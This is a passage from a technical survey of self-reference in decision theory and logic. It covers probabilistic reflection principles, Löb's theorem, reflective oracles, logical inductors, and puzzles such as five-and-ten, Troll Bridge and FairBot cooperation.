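MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. No expressive language can define its own truth, but a language can contain a probability function that describes itself almost perfectly. Standard responses to Tarski include discussing truth only in a separate, richer language and letting sentences like the liar be neither true nor false. The draft objects that the second approach leaves far too many self-referring sentences undefined, including harmless ones, and that the language cannot express which sentences are undefined. With probabilities, each of these sentences gets a number. The draft argues that little is lost, since we already have to treat most meaningful claims as uncertain.

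Tarski's theorem still limits which probability functions arithmetic can define. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) discusses probability functions, due to Gaifman and Snir, that give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic. If arithmetic could define such a function, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem forbids. One remedy is to require definability only for the probabilities of elementary empirical sentences. Christiano and colleagues avoid the problem by adding P to the language as a new symbol that arithmetic doesn't have to define.

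There was even some hope that using probabilities could avoid the paradoxes of set theory. Bertrand Russell's paradox concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. In a probabilistic set theory, every property might define a set, and Christiano noted that Russell's set would have to be a member of itself with probability 1/2. This idea was much less developed than the draft.

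The existence proof gives no method for calculating P, and no program can calculate any coherent P for a theory T such as PA or ZFC. If one could, we could run it on any sentence φ with increasing precision until its estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. If it ruled out 0, T would not refute φ, and if it ruled out 1, T would not prove φ. The program would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do for such theories.

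*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* presents a P, developed with Sam Eisenstat, that obeys the reflection principle and is as close to computable as coherence allows: a computer with a halting oracle could calculate it. The definition, which borrows from the chicken rule, first searches for a proof in T that P does not have some finite pattern of values. If it finds one, it gives P that pattern. So a consistent T can't rule out any pattern, and the fixed-point argument still works. But T can then prove very little about P, which makes P less useful for an agent that wants to reason about its own beliefs.

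The reflection principle does not solve the five-and-ten problem either. In an example from the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a sentence G′ is equivalent to "P(G′) < 0.1", so P(G′) = 0.1. Option A pays $10 if G′ is false and nothing if it is true, so it is worth $9 on average. Option B pays $5. But suppose the agent is certain to take B, and so believes its probability of taking A is at most infinitesimal. To evaluate A, it divides the probability of "G′ is true and I take A" by the probability of "I take A". The principle fixes each of these probabilities to within any positive real margin, but this does not constrain the ratio when both are infinitesimal. The ratio can be more than 1/2, in which case the agent values A at less than $5 and takes B.

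### Why the agent cannot believe the principle

An agent that obeys the reflection principle need not believe that it does. A coherent agent that obeys the principle must give probability 0 to the sentence "P is coherent, and P obeys the reflection principle for all φ, a and b".

The proof uses a sentence K with T ⊢ K ↔ P(K) < 1. Suppose that P(C) is positive.

1. Assume C, and assume P(K) < 1. By the principle inside C, P("P(K) < 1") = 1. The quoted sentence is equivalent to K, so by coherence P(K) = 1, which contradicts the assumption.
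2. So C implies P(K) = 1, and T can prove this.
3. The agent therefore gives "P(K) = 1" at least as much probability as C, which is more than 0.
4. By the converse of the reflection principle, P(K) really is 1.
5. But K is false in every description where P(K) = 1, and these have a total weight of at least P(C). So P(K) is at most 1 − P(C), which is less than 1. This contradicts step 4.

The draft already showed that P(C) cannot be 1. The stronger argument above also rules out a natural plan for gaining self-trust, which was to assign C a small probability and raise it by conditioning on more and more evidence.

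If P(K) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore of K, so P(K) would be 1. This contradiction shows that P(K) = 1. The agent is then certain that P(K) is less than 1, which is false. The error is infinitesimal, but it matters when the agent reasons about its own rules. An agent can be certain that it is coherent, but it is then also certain that it violates the reflection principle, even though it obeys it.

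Weaker principles can avoid this. One requires the agent's estimate of its own estimate of a quantity to equal that estimate. Some agents can satisfy this principle and be certain that they do. However, because it constrains only averages, it allows large errors that cancel out. For example, an agent could think P(G) is equally likely to be 0 or 1. G would be true in the first case and false in the second, so P(G) would be 1/2, which is also the average of 0 and 1. The agent would satisfy the principle while having almost no idea what its own probability is.

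### What happens to Löb's theorem

A counterexample confirms that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities. An agent that is certain of its own coherence is certain that 0 = 1 has probability 0. It is therefore certain of "if P(0 = 1) > 1/2, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false. If "has probability above 1/2" behaved like "is provable", the agent would have to accept 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem.

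Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, has a probabilistic counterpart. Let H be a sentence with T ⊢ H ↔ P(H) > 0.9, or informally, "my probability for this sentence is high". Löb's theorem makes Henkin's sentence provable, but the reflection principle doesn't force P(H) to be 1. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) shows that P(H) can only be 0, 0.9 or 1. If P(H) is above 0.9, the agent is certain of that, so P(H) = 1. If it is below 0.9, the agent is certain of that too, so P(H) = 0. The existence proof still works if we consider only assignments that give H any one of the three values, so all three are possible, and the principle doesn't favor believing H over rejecting it.

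The essay also identifies the step at which Löb's proof fails. Each derivability condition has an approximate counterpart. In place of D1, the agent gives probability 1 to whatever T proves. D2 holds, except that doubts about the premises add up. In place of D3, the agent gives probability 1 to "P(φ) > a" whenever P(φ) > a. The agent also has the converse of the reflection principle, which lets it rely on its own judgments. If all of Löb's proof also carried over, the agent would have to be certain of everything.

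For any sentence θ, take L with

T ⊢ L ↔ (if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1).

1. Suppose P(L) > 0. Then the agent is certain that P(L) > 0.
2. L and "P(L) > 0" together imply "P(θ) = 1", so the agent gives "P(θ) = 1" a positive probability.
3. By the converse of the reflection principle, P(θ) really is 1.
4. So if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1. This is exactly what L states.

At this point in Löb's original proof, L is a theorem, so it is provable that L is provable, and φ follows. Here we have shown that L is true of the agent's actual probabilities, but we used the reflection principle, which T does not contain. The agent could still come to believe L if the principle made it certain of what L states, that P(L) = 0 or P(θ) = 1. But the principle covers only strict inequalities, not exact values like these, so the proof stops here. If the agent isn't certain of θ, then P(L) = 0 even though L is true.

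*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* finds that replacing the exact values with approximate ones doesn't help. Using D3's counterpart in step 1 requires a strict inequality for P(L), but recognizing the conclusion would require a non-strict one. The proof works only if the gap between the two is zero, and the gap can only be made arbitrarily small.

Löb's proof fails here, but *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* cautions that the Löbian obstacle remains until someone has a computable version of the theory and a detailed account of how a self-modifying agent would use it.

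### What philosophers would give up

Philosophers arrived at the same sentences by asking whether a rational person's degrees of belief must be coherent. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie argued that aiming for accurate beliefs can require incoherence. He uses a sentence like G and assumes that the believer's actual probability for it determines whether it is true.

Suppose someone gives probability x to G and y to ¬G. A common measure of inaccuracy adds the squared differences between these probabilities and the truth values, 1 for true and 0 for false. If x is below 1/2, G is true, and the total is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 1/4. If x is at least 1/2, G is false, and the total is x² + (1 − y)². The smallest possible total is 1/4, at x = 1/2 and y = 1, which add up to 1.5. A coherent person has y = 1 − x and cannot get a total below 1/2.

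The usual defense of coherence is that someone with incoherent beliefs will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But in this case, even a coherent person will lose to a bettor who knows their probabilities. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if G is true. Someone who gives G a probability below 1/2 will sell the ticket for less than 50 cents and then owe $1, because G is true. Someone who gives it 1/2 or more will pay at least 50 cents for a ticket that pays nothing, because G is false.

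Caie's recommendation has an odd feature, however. It tells the person to be certain of ¬G and still give G a probability of 1/2. The person can see that G is false, but if they acted on this and lowered the probability, G would become true. Catrin Campbell-Moore disputed Caie's conclusion in a 2015 reply, *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence?*

Campbell-Moore's own approach, in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, drops the assumption that every sentence has a definite probability. It adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which starts with every statement about truth undecided and then settles them in stages. A statement about the truth of an ordinary sentence is settled early, and a statement about that statement is settled later, but the liar sentence is never settled. Campbell-Moore applies this method to probability, using a collection of possible worlds with probabilities over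 them. Some sentences then have only a range of probabilities, which for some of them is the full range from 0 to 1.

This also affects how we can describe an agent that knows its own probabilities. Campbell-Moore argues that principles describing such an agent should use a truth predicate, as in "if it is true that P(φ) is at least 1/2, the agent is certain of it". For a sentence like G, the theory may not settle whether the "if" part is true, so the principle can hold without contradiction. However, this requires a logic with gaps, which Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid.

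*Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2018) starts from truth instead of belief. In the revision theory of truth, we guess which sentences are true, use the guess to evaluate every sentence, and repeat the process with the result, even beyond all the finite stages. The liar sentence is true at one stage and false at the next. Its probability reflects how often it comes out true, so it is naturally 1/2. On some versions, the probability of any sentence φ equals the probability that φ is true. This replaces Tarski's requirement that φ and "φ is true" always have the same truth value. The liar can meet the new requirement because it and "the liar is true" can both have probability 1/2 even though they never have the same truth value.

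Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, keep ordinary logic and ask which axioms an agent's probabilities can obey when the language includes sentences about those probabilities. Their basic system has a rule like D1, by which anyone who has proved φ may conclude P(φ) = 1. It therefore has to give up the axiom "if P(φ) = 1, then φ", because with both, the sentence K from the impossibility argument would lead to a contradiction. If P(K) were 1, K would be true, and P(K) would be less than 1. So P(K) < 1, which proves K, and by the rule P(K) = 1. Cieśliński and colleagues think the loss is acceptable, because probability 1 does not have to guarantee truth. It seems natural to be certain of a simple observation even though it could have been otherwise.

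They also have to give up the introspection axiom "if P(φ) = 1, then P("P(φ) = 1") = 1". Suppose P(K) = 1. By introspection, the agent is certain that P(K) = 1, and therefore that K is false, but a coherent agent can't be certain of both K and its negation. So P(K) < 1, which again proves K, and the rule gives P(K) = 1, a contradiction. The agents of Christiano and colleagues violate this axiom too. They assign probability 1 to K but probability 0 to "P(K) = 1", because the reflection principle doesn't apply to exact values. The converse axiom, "if P("P(φ) = 1") = 1, then P(φ) = 1", causes no contradiction.

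Cieśliński and colleagues also show that a system containing their axioms is inconsistent if it proves, for every φ, "if this system proves φ, then P(φ) = 1". This schema seems a modest form of self-trust, since it requires proofs to justify only certainty, not truth. To derive the inconsistency, let φ be a sentence equivalent to the denial of its own instance of the schema. The system proves the instance, so it refutes φ and, by the rule, proves that P(φ) = 0. From this and the instance, it proves that it does not prove φ. The system has then proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

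Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a weaker form could work. In that form, the system would prove that, for every φ, the conditional probability of φ given that the system proves φ is 1 whenever it is defined.

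## Reflective oracles and logical inductors

The probability function in the last section is almost exactly right about itself, but no program can compute it. Reflective oracles later extended the same idea to programs that predict one another, and logical inductors turned it into a program that can run, though far too slowly for practical use.

### An oracle that may answer at random

In matching pennies, the first player wins if the two coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs, and each correctly predicts the other from its code. If the first shows heads, the second predicts this and shows tails. But then the first would have predicted tails and shown tails too. Every other combination fails in the same way. The game theorist Ken Binmore observed in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly only if it isn't playing in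 the game itself. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it covers only programs that don't consult it.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that does answer questions about programs that consult it. The programs can flip coins, so each has some probability of outputting 1. A query names a program M and a fraction p. Suppose for now that M always halts and outputs 0 or 1. The oracle O is reflective if it follows two rules for every query:

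- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. Each call is independent of the others, even when the query is the same.

An obvious attack on this oracle is a program that queries it about the program's own output and then does the opposite. Such a program M uses quining to call O(M, 1/2), then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0.

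1. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. Then the oracle always answers 1, so M always outputs 0, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability below 1/2. Then the oracle always answers 0, so M always outputs 1, which is again a contradiction.
3. So M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may randomize. If it answers 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q, so q = 1/2.

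The oracle answers this query by flipping a fair coin. M does the opposite of the answer it gets, but the oracle's rules allow either answer.

Asking twice doesn't defeat the oracle either. Suppose M outputs 1 when both answers are 0, and 0 otherwise. Its probability of outputting 1 must still be 1/2, so (1 − q)² = 1/2, where q is the probability that the oracle answers 1, or about 29%. M's probability of outputting 1 changes continuously with q, so it can't jump over 1/2, as a contradiction would require. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a single oracle is reflective on every query about every program.

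A program can use the oracle to find its own probability to any precision by repeatedly halving an interval. It can't confirm that the probability is exactly 1/2, because one random answer looks the same as a definite one. Fallenstein and colleagues also allow programs that may run forever. The oracle treats such a program as if it output 1 with some probability between its true probability of outputting 1 and its probability of not outputting 0. If the program never halts, this could be anything from 0 to 1, so the oracle's answers need not reveal whether a program halts.

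### Agents that model each other

An agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1, can choose between them with a single query. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let u(0) and u(1) be the payoffs when we substitute each action for the agent's output in the world's code. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that works out both payoffs and outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

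On average, this is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent therefore takes the action O(E, 1/2).

In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the $10 (payoff 1) and action 0 be taking the $5 (payoff 1/2). E outputs 1 with probability 3/4, so the agent takes the $10. The agent avoids spurious counterfactuals by treating its action as an intervention, as in causal decision theory.

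The world's code may contain other agents that use the same oracle. In matching pennies, let s be the probability that the first player shows heads, and t the probability that the second does. For the first player, heads wins with probability t and tails with probability 1 − t, so its program E outputs 1 with probability t. For the second player, E outputs 1 with probability 1 − s. If t were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and t would be 0. If t were below 1/2, the first would always show tails, so the second would always show heads and t would be 1. So t must be 1/2, and by the same reasoning so must s. The players randomize, as they should according to game theory, but their randomness comes from the oracle.

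In every finite game in which each player moves once, the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries. The oracle also determines which equilibrium they play, since every equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. The bargaining problem that arose for FairBot therefore remains, but the choice of oracle settles it before the agents start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two of these agents defect, as do other agents that intervene only on their own action.

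So far the agents have known the game and each other's code. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who start a repeated game without knowing each other's strategies can learn to predict each other, if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth. Meeting it requires a set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

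Small sets can meet this requirement. One example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the set of strategies that cooperate up to some round, or forever, but always defect once anyone has defected. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, one of them is a best response. The set of all computable strategies does not meet the requirement, because for any computable method of prediction, some computable opponent does the opposite of what the method predicts.

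*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with strategies that can consult a reflective oracle. These strategies include every computable strategy, and a program with the oracle can also calculate a best response to a weighted mixture of them all. An opponent that tries to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts ends up randomizing, as M did.

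The first existence proof gave no method for finding a reflective oracle. In 2016, Jan Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Wyeth and colleagues extend this to programs with more than two outputs. They also prove that some limit-computable strategies work in every computable game, even if the players don't know its rules. For any ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1.

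Each player in this result picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to the player's belief in it, and acts for a while as if it were true. The players must all consult the same oracle, which amounts to agreeing in advance on how to make their predictions of one another consistent.

### A market in mathematical sentences

On each day n, a logical inductor assigns every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, without using an oracle. A share of φ pays $1 if φ is true, so we can read the price as a probability. A theorem prover slowly releases theorems as the days pass. For example, by day n it may have released every sentence with a PA proof of at most n characters.

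A trader is a program that computes, on each day n, how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its trades must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the number of shares traded.

Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation using every assignment of true and false that agrees with the theorems released so far and obeys the basic rules for "not", "and" and "or". A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings under these assignments never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk only what it spent before the prover released the theorem, and would then gain 50 cents a day forever.

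Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. If a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Together they are worth at least $10 once the prover has released "φ or ψ".

A logical inductor is a computable market that no trader of this kind exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by combining all the traders into a single trader, giving each a limited budget and giving those later in the list smaller weights. If any trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true, so its total gain stays below $1. Because the trades are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

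Of the many properties that follow from the ban on exploitation, the most useful here is provability induction. If a program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, ... in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1. This holds even if the proof of φₙ is so long that the prover releases φₙ well after day n. If the price were below 99 cents on infinitely many of these days, a trader could repeatedly buy a share and wait for the proof.

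### Sentences about their own price

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence for each day that refers to its own price on that day:

χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8.

The prices Pₙ(χₙ) tend to 0.8. If the price were at most 79 cents on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on each of those days, and the prover would eventually confirm this by calculating that day's price. A trader who bought at 79 cents or less would receive $1 each time. If the price were at least 81 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling, since χₙ would then be false. The same argument works for any other margin and for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

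If a trader could buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every other price, it would profit at any price. Continuity rules this trader out, because its trades have to pass through zero between buying and selling as the price rises. This has the same effect as the open intervals in the reflection principle of the last section. But while that principle gives the liar sentence a probability of exactly 1/2, the price of χₙ only approaches 0.8 as n grows, and may be far from it for any particular n.

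We can tell whether each χₙ is true or false by calculating the price. The share of true sentences among the first n comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again. The price on day n lies just above or just below the threshold, but no efficient trader can find a profitable pattern in the difference.

### Confidence in PA and in later prices

Suppose the inductor uses PA, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, the inductor's day-n price for the sentence "no PA proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as n grows. Provability induction applies because each of these sentences is a theorem that can be written down quickly, even though its proof may be enormous.

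Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is unimpressive by itself, because a program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would do as well. Recognizing inconsistent theories is harder, and logical inductors do that too. If a program can quickly list a sequence of inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the nth theory is consistent" tends to 0, even when the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

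The sentence stating PA's full consistency, by contrast, covers proofs of every length. PA proves neither this sentence nor its negation, so its price settles strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell toward 0 instead, a trader could buy one share when it dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but its possible winnings would have no limit, because the prover would never refute the sentence. The same argument applied to the negation shows that the price can't approach 1.

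The inductor also trusts its later prices. Roughly, conditional on its price for φ being above 95% on some later day, it already gives φ a probability of at least 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for φ is low.

The exact theorem is more guarded. Let φ₁, φ₂, ... be sentences that a program can quickly write out, and for each n let m be some later day. Define a weight w that is 0 if Pₘ(φₙ) is at most p, and rises continuously to 1 as Pₘ(φₙ) passes p by a small margin. Let Eₙ be the expected value according to the prices on day n, and let [φₙ] be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

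Eₙ(w × [φₙ]) ≥ p × Eₙ(w) − error,

where the error tends to 0 as n grows.

Self-referential sentences make the gradual weight necessary. Let φₙ be equivalent to "Pₘ(φₙ) < 1/2". If the later price is 1/2 or more, then φₙ is false, so conditional on that, the inductor should give φₙ a probability near 0, not 1/2. A theorem with a sharp cutoff would therefore be wrong. With the gradual weight, w is positive only when φₙ is false, so the left side of the inequality is about 0. Eₙ(w) must then tend to 0 too, and it does, because the later price will be so close to 1/2 that w is small.

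If the inductor assigns a very low probability to its later price exceeding p, both sides of the inequality are close to 0, and the error term leaves the conditional probability almost unconstrained.

### Why Löb's theorem still holds

None of this lets PA prove new instances of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the instance for a sentence only if it already proves the sentence itself. The instance for ⊥ states PA's consistency, and the probability a logical inductor assigns to it does not converge to 1.

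The inductor becomes confident only of versions that bound the proof's length, such as "if φ has a proof of at most f(n) characters, then φ". PA already proves each of these separately, by checking the finitely many possible proofs. Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length doesn't apply, because it requires a single proof that covers all large n.

Confidence in later prices also differs from the soundness schema because it concerns prices instead of proofs, has a blurred threshold, and has an error that disappears only in the limit. The proof of Löb's theorem depends on chaining exact implications together inside PA. Garrabrant and colleagues also assume PA is consistent when they prove these results, so an agent that reasoned only in PA could not use the same proofs to certify its own market.

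The guarantee holds only in the limit, which is a serious weakness for an agent that has to act on a particular day. No program can calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. If one could, we could decide whether any sentence φ is provable in PA, which no program can do. We would search for a proof of φ while also watching for a price after the calculated day that was below 1 by more than the margin. If φ is unprovable, its price settles below 1, so for a small enough margin we would eventually see such a price.

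We could set every price on day 23 to 0, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because the definition allows any finite number of bad days. The parent in the Löbian obstacle has to decide today whether to build its child, but these theorems don't guarantee that today's prices are any good.

### A bet that never comes due

The gap in the self-trust theorem also appears when an agent uses a logical inductor to make decisions. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. It uses that day's prices to estimate its payoff conditional on taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher estimate. In the example from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the richest trader's false bet keeps this agent taking the $5.

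The trader starts with most of the money in the market and builds its conditional bet from ordinary shares. It buys one share of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" and sells one share of "the agent takes the $10". If the agent takes the $5, both shares are worthless. If the agent takes the $10 and receives it, only the second share pays, and the trader owes $1.

1. Suppose a share of "the agent takes the $10" costs 2 cents. The rich trader keeps making the conditional bet until "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" costs almost 2 cents as well. The other traders don't have enough money to push the price back down.
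2. The agent divides the second price by the first. It concludes that if it takes the $10, it will almost certainly get nothing.
3. The rich trader also bets, correctly, that if the agent takes the $5, it will get $5. The agent compares about $5 with about $0 and takes the $5.
4. The prover confirms that the agent took the $5 and got $5. Both shares in the false conditional bet are now worthless. The trader paid about as much for one as it received for the other, so it can afford the same bets the next day.

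(If the prover needs more than a day to confirm the result, the trader can wait and bet on only some of the days.)

The rich trader would lose money if the agent ever took the $10, but its bets keep the agent from taking it. Traders who bet against the rich trader win nothing, because their bets only pay out if the agent takes the $10. No trader can exploit the mistake, so the market still counts as a logical inductor.

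This is consistent with provability induction. PA proves that the agent never both takes the $10 and gets nothing, so the price of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" tends to 0. But the agent never takes the $10, so the price of "the agent takes the $10" also tends to 0. The agent acts on the ratio of the two prices, which can stay near 1 while both shrink. Trusting later prices doesn't correct the error either, since the rich trader will still be making the same bets.

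One reader of the post pointed out that this example can be repaired by requiring the inductor to give probability 1 to everything the prover has released and to obey the basic rules of logic exactly. Then, once the prover has released "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10", the price of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" is exactly 0, and the rich trader can't raise it. But the same reader notes that the example is only an illustration. Agents of this kind are meant for problems where they can't prove an action's outcome in time and have to generalize from experience, so they have no such theorem to block the bet.

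Another reader asked whether a trader with most of the money was a realistic worry. Someone replied that these markets are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often study the worst case. The reader had also suggested adding well-funded traders who bet that every action has at least a small chance of happening. This would raise the price of "the agent takes the $10", but the rich trader would still lose nothing as long as the agent took the $5. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, as it does when it explores at random.

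## What the proofs have in common and where they differ

The rich trader's bet keeps an agent from taking the $10, much as a spurious proof does in the five-and-ten problem. But the bet uses neither a self-referential sentence nor Löb's theorem, so similar failures can have different causes. We have to compare the proofs to see which of the seven cases belong together.

### Acting on a proof and making it true

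The five-and-ten problem, Troll Bridge and the match between two FairBots share one argument.

1. A program responds to a proof of some sentence φ in a way that makes φ true.
2. PA can verify this from the program's code, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ.

In the five-and-ten problem, φ is "if the agent takes the $5 bill, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 bill, it gets nothing", and the agent makes φ true by taking the $5. In Troll Bridge, φ is "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Once PA proves this, the agent can cross only for a reason that makes the troll blow up the bridge. For the FairBots, φ is "both programs cooperate".

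These steps work whether or not φ is desirable. *Comparing Payor & Löb* turns them into a recipe for bringing about a desirable x, which is to arrange things so that a proof of x would make x true. x then follows. An agent could even search for the best x that it can bring about this way. In a comment on the essay, a reader warns that giving a program the property □x → x amounts to endorsing x. For a bad x, the reader calls this "harmful fatalism", because the agent goes along with an outcome only because a proof predicts it. The reader suggests arranging □x → ¬x for a bad x instead. PA then cannot prove x unless PA is inconsistent, although x may still happen.

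The chicken rule makes the agent take the $10 if PA proves x, where x is the sentence "the agent does not take the $10", so PA ⊢ □x → ¬x. This makes x resemble Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, whereas the self-confirming programs make φ resemble Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability.

Troll Bridge involves both diagonalization and Löb's theorem. For the agent that needs a proof, "the agent stays" is equivalent to PA's consistency, as is Gödel's sentence. The agent therefore can't prove that it stays, which is the purpose of the chicken rule. But the equivalence also means that the agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent, and the troll punishes exactly those crossings. So the chicken rule blocks one self-confirming proof but helps make another possible.

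The world-by-world method for modal agents shows why the three steps work. φ is true at world 0, and its truth carries over from each world to the next, as in the match between two FairBots. Löb's theorem is this ordinary induction carried over to PA. World v is accessible from world w if the truth of □ statements at w depends on v. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the modal form of the theorem is valid in an arrangement of worlds exactly when accessibility is transitive and there is no endless chain of worlds, each accessible from the one before. The induction needs the second condition to have a starting point.

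### Self-trust runs the other way

The parent in the Löbian obstacle needs a premise of the same form, □φ → φ, but its code does not supply one. Here φ is "if the child takes action c, the parent's goal comes true". The child responds to a proof of φ by taking c, which does not make φ true. At world 0, the child has a "proof" for every action, takes one, and may well fail. PA cannot rule out world 0, so it cannot prove the premise.

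FairBot's programmer can write the premise into the program, but the parent would have to derive it from general confidence in the proof system, which Löb's theorem rules out.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* describes both situations with one equivalence. It calls □x "belief" in x and □(□x → x) "trust" that the belief is reliable. By the internal version of Löb's theorem,

PA ⊢ □(□x → x) ↔ □x.

Researchers usually treat Löb's theorem as an obstacle, since it implies that an agent can prove "if I can prove x, then x is true" only if it can already prove x. FairBot's programmer uses the same theorem to get cooperation. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so when two FairBots play each other, they can prove that if mutual cooperation is provable, it will happen. By Löb's theorem, mutual cooperation is therefore provable.

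One failed repair for the obstacle mixed up the two uses. It used a safety test that an action could pass if there was a proof that it passed. Such a proof does make the action pass, as in FairBot's case, but doesn't affect whether the action is safe.

### The seven cases side by side

The last column of the table gives an assumption whose removal makes the problem go away. In the two cooperation cases, Löb's theorem helps, so the column instead gives an assumption the cooperation depends on.

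| Case | What refers to itself | Löb's theorem in the proof? | Effect | Fixed point | Assumption to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | an agent that searches for proofs about its own choice | yes | harms: the agent takes the $5 | diagonal sentence | the agent judges an action by what follows logically from taking it |
| Troll Bridge | an agent, and a troll that reacts to its reasons | yes | harms: the agent avoids a safe bridge | diagonal sentence | a proof about crossing settles what the agent expects from crossing |
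| Self-trusting successors | a proof system that has to vouch for itself | yes | harms: the parent lacks a proof it needs | diagonal sentence | the parent needs a proof that whatever the child proves is true |
| Cooperation by proof | two programs that read each other's code | yes | helps | diagonal sentence in the proof, unique GL solution for the outcome | the programs act on proofs of cooperation |
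| Cooperation with limited proofs | the same programs with a limit of k characters | yes, in its bounded form | helps | diagonal sentence that mentions k | the limit outgrows every multiple of log k |
| Probabilities about probabilities | a sentence about its own probability | no | none | self-consistent assignment | the agent knows its probabilities exactly |
| Reflective oracles and logical inductors | a program that asks the oracle about itself, a sentence about its own price | no | none | self-consistent assignment | the oracle never answers at random, and trades may jump as prices change |

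### Three kinds of fixed point

All seven cases involve fixed points, but the word covers three different things.

The diagonal lemma shows how to construct a sentence ψ with ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝), but different solutions need not be equivalent. For example, if F is the property "has an even code number", then 0 = 0 is a solution if its code number is even, because PA proves both sides of the equivalence. The sentence 0 = 1 is also a solution if its code number is odd, because PA refutes both sides.

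Such disagreements disappear when the sentence refers to itself only inside a □. The fixed-point theorem of GL then makes the solution unique, up to provable equivalence. Anyone who designs modal agents soon notices the effect. *Is there only one FairBot?* remarks that differently motivated rules for cooperation keep turning out to be FairBot's. Payor's rule, for example, is to cooperate if PA proves "if I provably cooperate, the opponent cooperates". With p for the agent's cooperation and q for the opponent's, this is

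p ↔ □(□p → q).

To compare it with FairBot, substitute FairBot's rule, □q, for p. We have to check that □q is equivalent to □(□□q → q).

1. If q is provable, then so is any conditional that ends in q. This gives one direction.
2. For the other, suppose □(□□q → q). By D3, □q implies □□q, so □(□q → q) also holds.
3. The internal version of Löb's theorem then gives □q.

So □q solves the equation for Payor's rule, and by uniqueness every other solution is equivalent to it. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented the two rules as different programs. Its July 2026 follow-up is titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot".

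A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* works out how little room there is. Consider agents that look only at what the opponent does to them and whose rules never put one □ inside another. Up to equivalence, just four of these agents are unexploitable, and FairBot is the only one of the four that cooperates with itself. (With one □ inside another, there are more.)

The third kind of fixed point is a self-consistent assignment of probabilities, which exists because of continuity and convexity. In the simplest case, a continuous function maps each number from 0 to 1 to a number in the same range. Its graph has to meet the line y = x somewhere, but the proof doesn't show where, and there may be several such points. For example, a game can have many equilibria, so agents that use reflective oracles have to share one oracle, while modal agents need no prior agreement.

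### What Lawvere's theorem covers

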